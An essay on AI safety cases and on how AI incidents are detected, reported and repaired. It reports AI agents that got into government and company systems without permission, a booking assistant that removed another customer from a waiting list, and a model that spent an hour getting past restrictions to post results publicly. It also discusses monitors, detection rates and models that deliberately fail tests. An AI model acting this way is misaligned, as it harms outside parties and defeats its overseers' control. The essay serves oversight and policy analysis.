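*Safety Cases*, published by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues in March 2024, proposed a method for frontier AI. Developers first specify the outcomes they must rule out, which in this paper means billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They justify their assumptions about how people will use the system, for instance that nobody will steal the model's parameters. They then divide the system into parts and examine how each could contribute to a catastrophe.

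Later that year Buhl and colleagues sketched a case with a numerical goal. They defined unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the 3/n rule, a test would need 30 million years without such an event to support that figure, so any support has to come from the argument. The sketched case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, after which it expires and the developer must write a new one. Buhl and colleagues offered the sketch as an illustration, not as a case good enough for a real system. They also said a case must explain why a model below the company's own capability thresholds is safe enough, as well as prove that the company kept to them.

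The UK's AI Security Institute had already made safety cases a research topic when Goemans and colleagues published a safety case template for cyberattack risks in November 2024. The template's main argument is *inability*, meaning that the model can't do a dangerous task even if somebody wants it to. The developer identifies ways an attacker might use the model, derives test tasks from them and shows that the model fails those tasks.

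An inability argument stops working once the model passes the tests. Developers can then argue that they can contain or monitor the model well enough to prevent serious harm, or that the model won't misuse its abilities. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the second argument for a model trained by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges who is right. The developer must defend four claims. The first is that training has come close to an equilibrium, in which neither side could do much better by arguing differently. The second is that the system rarely makes mistakes in such an equilibrium. The third is that its error rate will stay below a stated limit while it continues to learn in use. The fourth is that the system can't cause unacceptable harm with that few mistakes. A system that makes one mistake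 in 10,000 answers will make about 100 in a million, so the fourth claim holds only where no single answer can do great damage.

These were outlines. Anthropic, which published its own sketches in 2024, estimated that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible, but hoped a case could ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

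Lee and colleagues try to turn such sketches into a reusable method. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence that appear in AI safety cases and provide templates for combining them. One template is for systems whose answers nobody can mark as right or wrong. Their case study is a government system that evaluates tenders, where experienced officials may well disagree about which bid is best. The developer might argue that the system does no worse than the officials it assists, but Lee and colleagues point out that often nobody has certified the people or systems used as the baseline. The company supplying the underlying model can also change it without notice, so that the safety case describes a system that no longer exists. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to connect the claims to continuing measurements, and regulators to keep a register of each approved version.

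In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's guidelines do not cover use of the finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

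OpenAI's most useful addition to the safety case is a dissent report, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another member of the team looks for holes in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the people responsible for the training run must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees and then by the public.

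### Arguing from tests at release

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, published the most detailed critique of research on safety cases for frontier AI in March 2026. Frontier AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in reactors and aircraft. The critics argue that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods that reactor and aircraft engineers rely on.

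Their main objection is that most frontier safety cases begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to release. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the evidence. For a language model, such decisions include which texts to remove from the training data and whether to adopt a design that hides more of the model's reasoning. A developer who first writes a safety case at release can no longer easily change these decisions. The Nimrod safety case had a similar problem, since it was written after the aircraft had been in service for decades.

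The critics also find claims with no argument linking them to the evidence. For example, the cyberattack template cites evidence directly for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The equivalent in the laboratory example would be drawing the conclusion from the trial result without explaining why the harmless task is a good substitute.

There is no obvious reason why AI developers could not use safety cases and standards together, as carmakers do. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators might eventually turn successful arguments into hard standards. The critics object that safety cases exist to avoid rigid rules and must change with the system. This further objection is less persuasive, because the critics also call the lack of industry standards one of the most significant difficulties for AI safety cases and cite ISO 26262 as a model of what is missing. If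 twenty cases all used the same harmless task as a substitute for a dangerous one, a standard could reasonably specify how to run that test.

Feakins and colleagues present their own safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing safety arguments that was used for about three quarters of British military aircraft by 2014. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events below it are the model helping somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims but does not. The diagram divides the controls for each event into those that apply during development, at release and afterwards.

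The text describes how a developer might handle the weapons hazard. The model has learned dangerous facts from its training data, which is too vast for anyone to remove every one. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone with the authority to do so then accepts the remaining risk in writing, including any new risk the remedies have created, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

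This is a better record of decisions than a test report. But the case study takes its evidence from published research on various models, so it shows how to structure a safety argument without establishing that any one system is safe. It also covers only two of many hazards, as the authors acknowledge, and its top-level goal would follow only if someone had found and controlled the others. It does not specify how much dangerous material a developer must filter out. Aviation's safety record is evidence that careful development produces safe aircraft, but developers of language models would have to produce their own evidence that their methods work, for example by comparing the capabilities of two small models, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

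### Whether safety cases distort judgement

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to safety cases in general because he thinks they make people reason worse. He would prefer developers to collect evidence and publish risk reports. A safety case succeeds only if it concludes that the system is safe, whereas a risk report can do its job even if it concludes that the risk is high. Anthropic's rewritten policy requires regular risk reports, which is closer to what Greenblatt wants.

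Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a bad safety case. They say that in good practice, engineers gather evidence about risks throughout development and use the case to organise what they find. They count him as an ally because safety engineers have long made the same complaint about paper safety.

The reply is right about what safety cases are for, but the Nimrod's safety case came from experienced aerospace companies working for a ministry that had its own standard for safety cases. Their experience did not stop them from assuming that the aircraft was safe. Experience in other industries does not settle the dispute either. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Risk reports have a different weakness. If a report estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe, somebody must still decide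 whether to release the model and will need reasons for that decision.

### Searching for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter this bias. The method requires the people who write and review a case to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument could fail. In the laboratory example, a reviewer might suspect that the volunteers gave up early because they had nothing to gain from success. The developer could repeat the trial with a large bonus, or show that the volunteers worked as long as a determined person would. If neither is possible, the doubt stays in the case, and the developer must explain why it is small enough to accept. The aim is to reach a point where nobody can think of realistic new information that would change the decision.

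The method also asks how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a model is dangerous or harmless, and the model then does badly in a test of laboratory knowledge. If a harmless model would do badly 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time, the probability that the model is harmless rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

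Now suppose a dangerous model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly, so that it fails 80% of the time. With this defeater, the same test result raises the probability only from 50% to about 53%, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence.

Doubts about the claims in a safety case also add up. The laboratory case rests on four smaller claims. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. Buhl and colleagues' sketch requires a yearly risk below 1 in 10 million. A false claim wouldn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, but a reviewer with this much doubt about the argument can't use it to show that the risk is that low.

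Someone has to search for evidence against a safety case, and OpenAI's dissent report assigns that task to a named person. Clymer and colleagues make a similar proposal, that reviewers should read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are wary of this because the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. But the Nimrod's safety case would have benefited from an opposing argument, and the ministry's decision not to replace safety cases with risk cases is weak evidence against using both.

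Someone paid by the company to challenge its safety case may hold back, while an outside reviewer may not have enough access. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, but not to the designs of its models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its safety systems but, according to METR, redacted some of what they could publish. The same article reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had earlier written safety-case sketches. The three had warned colleagues that possible new designs could make models harder to understand, which would be a defeater for any safety case that depends on reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising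 concerns, which they dispute.

TheZvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises OpenAI's guidelines as far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries in part that they rely on listing the remaining risks, since a reader can't tell from a list whether it is complete. Defeaters raise the same problem, because a reviewer's failure to find any can reflect the reviewer's limits as well as the strength of the case.

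### Who decides what is acceptably safe

Under British law, reviewers of a conventional safety case check whether the company has reduced risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". This means the company must take every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test is stricter than the Hand formula, under which the maker of the driverless car could leave out a $200 guard that prevented only $50 of expected loss. A British regulator might still require that guard, because a cost four times the benefit is not necessarily grossly disproportionate.

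The British test works poorly for the worst AI risks. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems to be infinite. They think the test helps with this, but if the possible loss has no limit, no cost is disproportionate to preventing it, and a developer could never stop adding precautions. For these risks, a reviewer needs a limit on the probability of the loss instead.

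British regulators have published limits on tolerable risk. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A reviewer of a chemical plant can therefore compare the company's estimate with a figure that a public body chose and defended. OpenAI's governance framework contains no such limit, so a reviewer of its model would have to choose a figure first or accept the company's.

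A safety case therefore leaves the reviewer to decide what counts as acceptably safe, though it puts that question in a much better form than "reasonable care" does. The reviewer of the laboratory case can ask why the limit is 5 points and not 2, how many people are likely to try, and what would happen if the volunteers were unmotivated. The developer has to answer, and may not proceed if the answers are poor. This is an improvement on a framework that refers only to "meaningful" help, but it depends on a reviewer who can refuse permission.

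At OpenAI those reviewers are the company's own senior leaders, and the company says its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. On 1 December 2026 InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* reported that OpenAI wants something similar for the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models. The proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

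## What can be detected and repaired after an incident

A system may still hurt people, no matter how good the argument for its safety is. Somebody then has to notice the harm and find its cause, and the developer has to repair the system and show that the repair worked. Each of these four tasks is harder for a learned system than for ordinary software.

### One faulty file

When CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file in July 2024, millions of computers crashed, so the harm was obvious. Engineers identified the flaw within hours, according to Shaw. CrowdStrike's analysis explains the flaw in terms programmers can follow. The new file made the program check 21 values, but another part of the program supplied a list of only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the list, and Windows crashed.

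The company withdrew the file and added a check on the number of values. An engineer could then test the repair by loading the old file into the new program. The old program crashed every time it read that file, so one computer was enough for the test. The test showed whether this fault was fixed, but it could not rule out others.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then 8.5 million machines had crashed. The disruption lasted for days because people had to restart many of them by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one computer in a thousand, about 8,500 would have crashed, and the engineers would have learned just as much.

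Ordinary software can also do harm that nobody recognises. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, many of them on the evidence of an accounting program called Horizon. The program could show shortfalls when no money was missing. Unlike a crash, which is obviously a computer problem, a false shortfall looks like theft, and for years the Post Office insisted that the program was reliable.

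### A change to a waiting list

An AI system's failures can be just as hard to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security and intelligence agency, commented on a case that ABC News reported in August. An AI assistant booking gym classes for a user made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list.

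The booking system kept working, and the user got what they had asked for. The other customer could easily have assumed the class was full.

An engineer can read the assistant's log to see which action removed the customer's name, but the log does not show why the model took that action. If the engineer repeats the request, the assistant may do something else, because a language model's output is partly random and the bookings have changed in the meantime. Even if the failure recurs, there is no faulty line of code to find.

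The developer could add a guard, an ordinary program that stops the assistant from altering other customers' records. Engineers could test the guard much as they would test CrowdStrike's repair. The developer could also retrain the model to respect other people's bookings. Retraining may help in cases the guard's programmer did not foresee, but the retrained assistant might also refuse a receptionist's legitimate request to take somebody off a list.

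Neither repair puts the customer back on the waiting list. The assistant could not reverse the removal, so someone at the gym would have to find out about it first.

### How much harm precedes the first notice

Suppose an agent commits a certain harmful act once in 100,000 runs, and people notice one such act in ten. On average, the agent will run a million times and commit about ten harmful acts before anyone notices one. That would take about a day at a company with a million runs a day, but almost three years at a company with a thousand.

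The number of harmful acts before the company learns of the problem does not depend on how rare they are. If people notice each act with probability d, the average number of acts up to and including the first one they notice is

1/d

If the chance d that someone notices a given harmful act is 1 in 10, the agent commits ten such acts on average by the time someone first notices one. Making the acts ten times rarer delays that first notice but doesn't change the average. Raising d to 9 in 10 reduces it to about one. With d at 1 in 10, the chance that nobody notices any of the first 28 acts is 0.9²⁸, or about 5%.

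After a repair, the developer wants to show that the rate of harmful acts is now below one in 100,000 runs. If people noticed every harmful act, 300,000 runs without one would give 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. Since people notice only one in ten, the developer needs three million runs with no harmful act noticed. If the repair had no effect, the agent would commit about 30 more harmful acts during those runs.

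This calculation assumes that the repair leaves d unchanged, which may be false after retraining. Suppose the developer trains the model against the acts that people noticed, and the model still does harm just as often, but in ways that people notice only once in 100 times. The expected number of notices in three million runs falls from 3 to 0.3, and the chance of having none is e⁻⁰·³, or about 74%. The developer would probably see no notices and conclude that the repair had worked.

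Nobody knows d exactly, because it depends on violations that went unnoticed. A developer can estimate it by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many the monitors flag. If they flag 45 of 50, d is probably high for violations of that kind, but it could be far lower for kinds the developer didn't think to plant.

### Who noticed in 2026

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long it can take to notice that AI models have gained access to another organisation's systems without permission. In each, a developer was training or testing the models.

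One of these systems was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces much of OpenAI's explanation. An experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had trouble finding the figure and ended up in non-public parts of the portal. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

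Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June UTC). OpenAI had the evidence in its own records but did not find the breach until almost eight weeks later, on 11 August according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

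OpenAI then took another month to tell the agency responsible, Services Australia. On 10 September it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies heard about it nine days after the email. The public found out on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*.

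OpenAI had begun searching its old records because of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Hugging Face detected the breach itself and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though METR later reported that about 700 agents had taken part.

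On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests, as the advisory firm Sibenco notes in a summary of that summer's disclosures. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the misconfigured tests dated back to April.

| Incident | Event | Developer aware | Public aware | From event to public |
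|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September | 98 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 3 to 5 days for the attack |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | About three months or more for the earliest |

The shortest delay was at a technology company that monitored its own systems. Three cases are too few for a reliable average, and because all three were eventually noticed, they probably make detection look better than it is.

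Developers can shorten these delays. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if a model interacts with the internet in an unexpected way. He said that because of this, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases involving Australian sites.

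### Agreeing on what happened

An AI agent leaves a more complete record of its actions than most accident investigators get. Even so, OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In its public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), as reproduced by Gibson, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Either the reviewers had found more in the meantime, or OpenAI used "credentials" differently in the two texts.

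It can also be unclear whether an incident occurred. OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian sites. At one of them, the Victorian health department, agents retrieved settings and aggregate survey statistics from a reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the policies of the agency that runs the system. Even with a complete log of what the agents did, an investigator would need those policies to judge whether the access was allowed, just as a tester needs an oracle to judge whether a program's output is correct.

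At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get around access controls and failed, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus on the definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Its working definition includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, so the failed attempts would count as incidents.

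According to Information Age, the agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from the Institute. If a monitor had flagged the failed attempt as an incident, OpenAI could have stopped the agent before the breach.

### Harm that nobody reports

If the developer's records do not reveal a harm, somebody outside has to report it. American makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the reports for AI devices from 2010 to 2023. It linked 943 reports to 823 devices, but more than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, leaving at most about 19 reports for the more than 800 others.

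Those devices may be extremely safe, but it is more likely that people rarely recognise their failures. Software that overlooks a tumour on a scan does not visibly break down, and the patient's doctor may discover the tumour months later and have no reason to suspect the software. The reports also do not include how often doctors used each device, so even a complete set would not give a failure rate.

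*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) cites evidence that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. In healthcare, incident reporting works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action. An AI incident database would therefore probably achieve much less than aviation's system if nobody had the power to order repairs.

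### Turning failures into tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company tried to repair a model after failures that the company's tests had missed. The model was designed to work unsupervised for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, saw it misbehave and paused access.

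In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only on the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, so a test that ended after half an hour would have made the new model look as safe as the old ones.

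OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by an Anthropic model. This caused no harm, but it shows that a repair can do little once information has spread.

In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so the problem was visible only in the whole sequence. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can pause the work until the user has looked at it.

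It also turned the failures into new tests and reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It found something like a cause: the models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and training them to do so improved their behaviour. This explanation is less exact than a missing 21st value, but engineers can measure the weakness and work on it.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. The replays in effect measured d, although OpenAI published no figure for it. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity, but this was partly luck, because one of them was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it had not timed out.

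OpenAI warns that a replay may not reproduce the original failure, because the model's behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If an unrepaired model misbehaves in one replay out of five, ten replays in a row will show no misbehaviour about 11% of the time, a possibility CrowdStrike's engineers did not have to allow for.

OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it restored access several weeks earlier. It published this on 20 July, a month after the Medicare breach, which nobody at the company knew about at the time. The statement may well be true, because it described internal use and the breach happened in training and evaluation. But how reassuring it is depends on how much OpenAI was able to detect.

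### A recall that did not end the problem

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had to repair a failure that was much easier to define. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing while it picks up or drops off children. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin found that Waymo's cars were driving past these buses, and by late November it had counted 19 violations. According to the district, five of them happened after Waymo had told it that a software update would solve the problem.

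In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The company had already finished installing the new version by 17 November, so no cars had to go to a workshop. The district kept reporting violations after the update, and in January 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry.

Traffic law set out what the cars should have done, and nobody disputed it. A child stepping onto a public road from behind a bus is one of the first hazards an analyst would list. The buses also carried cameras, so the district could notice violations that would have gone unseen elsewhere. Even so, the first repairs did not stop the violations.

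A week without violations after an update would have been little evidence that the update had worked. The 19 violations came at a rate of a little over one a week. If violations occur independently, the district would have needed about two weeks without one to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and more than five months of school without one to conclude that it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level.

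### Deadlines that start when the developer knows

Laws on AI incidents mostly regulate what happens after somebody notices one. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it, ten days if it involves a death, and two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The EU code of practice for general-purpose models allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

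If a 15-day reporting limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 26 August, 15 days earlier than it did, because it became aware of the breach on 11 August. Services Australia could still have learned of the breach 69 days after it happened, since OpenAI took 54 days to notice it. A two-day limit would have reduced the total to 56 days. If OpenAI had detected the breach within two days and taken the full 15 to report it, the total would have been 17 days.

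Deadlines of this kind can also give a company a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Australian cases because it chose to search its old records. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report and so would have missed no deadline. Legislators could require developers to keep logs and monitor them. They could also count the deadline from when the developer *should* have known about an incident, but a court would then have to decide how many of a billion runs a reasonably careful company would review.

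Even "aware" needs a definition. Under the FDA's rules for medical devices, a manufacturer becomes aware when any of its employees does. An AI developer's automated monitor may flag a suspicious run on Saturday night without any employee reading the alert until Tuesday. A law would have to specify whether the reporting period starts when the monitor flags the run or when an employee reads the alert.

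The definition of an incident matters even more, because the reporting deadline applies only to events that meet it. SB 53 covers mainly events that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the theft of statistics from a health portal would probably fall outside it. Arnold and Llerena use the Hugging Face attack to argue for better information-sharing requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone of breaches by their agents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

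The Australian government commissioned a Rapid Review of the Medicare case in September and accepted all its recommendations in November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports 18 recommendations. The review recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting, within a fixed time, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that agents cause. It also recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

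The last two recommendations conflict, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason to report as little as possible. Australia already limits how the authorities can use some of the information companies disclose about cyber incidents, and the review suggests something similar for AI. The government has not yet decided what counts as a notifiable incident or how quickly companies must report it. Infobae notes that the government also wants better sharing of information about AI incidents. Some of that requires no AI expertise, such as checking the inbox more often, since OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half.

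### When the first failure is one too many

Since tests cannot cover everything, OpenAI wants developers to learn from use by starting with a few users, watching closely and being ready to stop. This is sensible for failures that are fairly common and not too harmful, but less useful for rare ones. If a harmful act occurs once in 100,000 runs, a trial of 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of including it.

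Better monitoring does not solve this problem either. Even if people noticed every harmful act (d = 1), one act would still have happened by the time they noticed. Some acts can be repaired, as when a gym puts a customer back on a waiting list, but nobody can recall a virus that a model has helped somebody release.

For safety-critical uses of machine learning, the National Academies want to move away from investigating safety after accidents. They think manufacturers should demonstrate that a system is safe enough before people use it widely, and that boards like those that review experiments on human subjects should examine trials in advance. This approach again depends on the specifications, tests and safety cases that developers find hard to supply.

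Developers can still learn about an intolerable failure from milder ones, if the milder ones come first and somebody treats them as warnings. The Medicare breach happened more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have learned from it that its agents were getting into other organisations' systems, but nobody at the company found it in the records until August.
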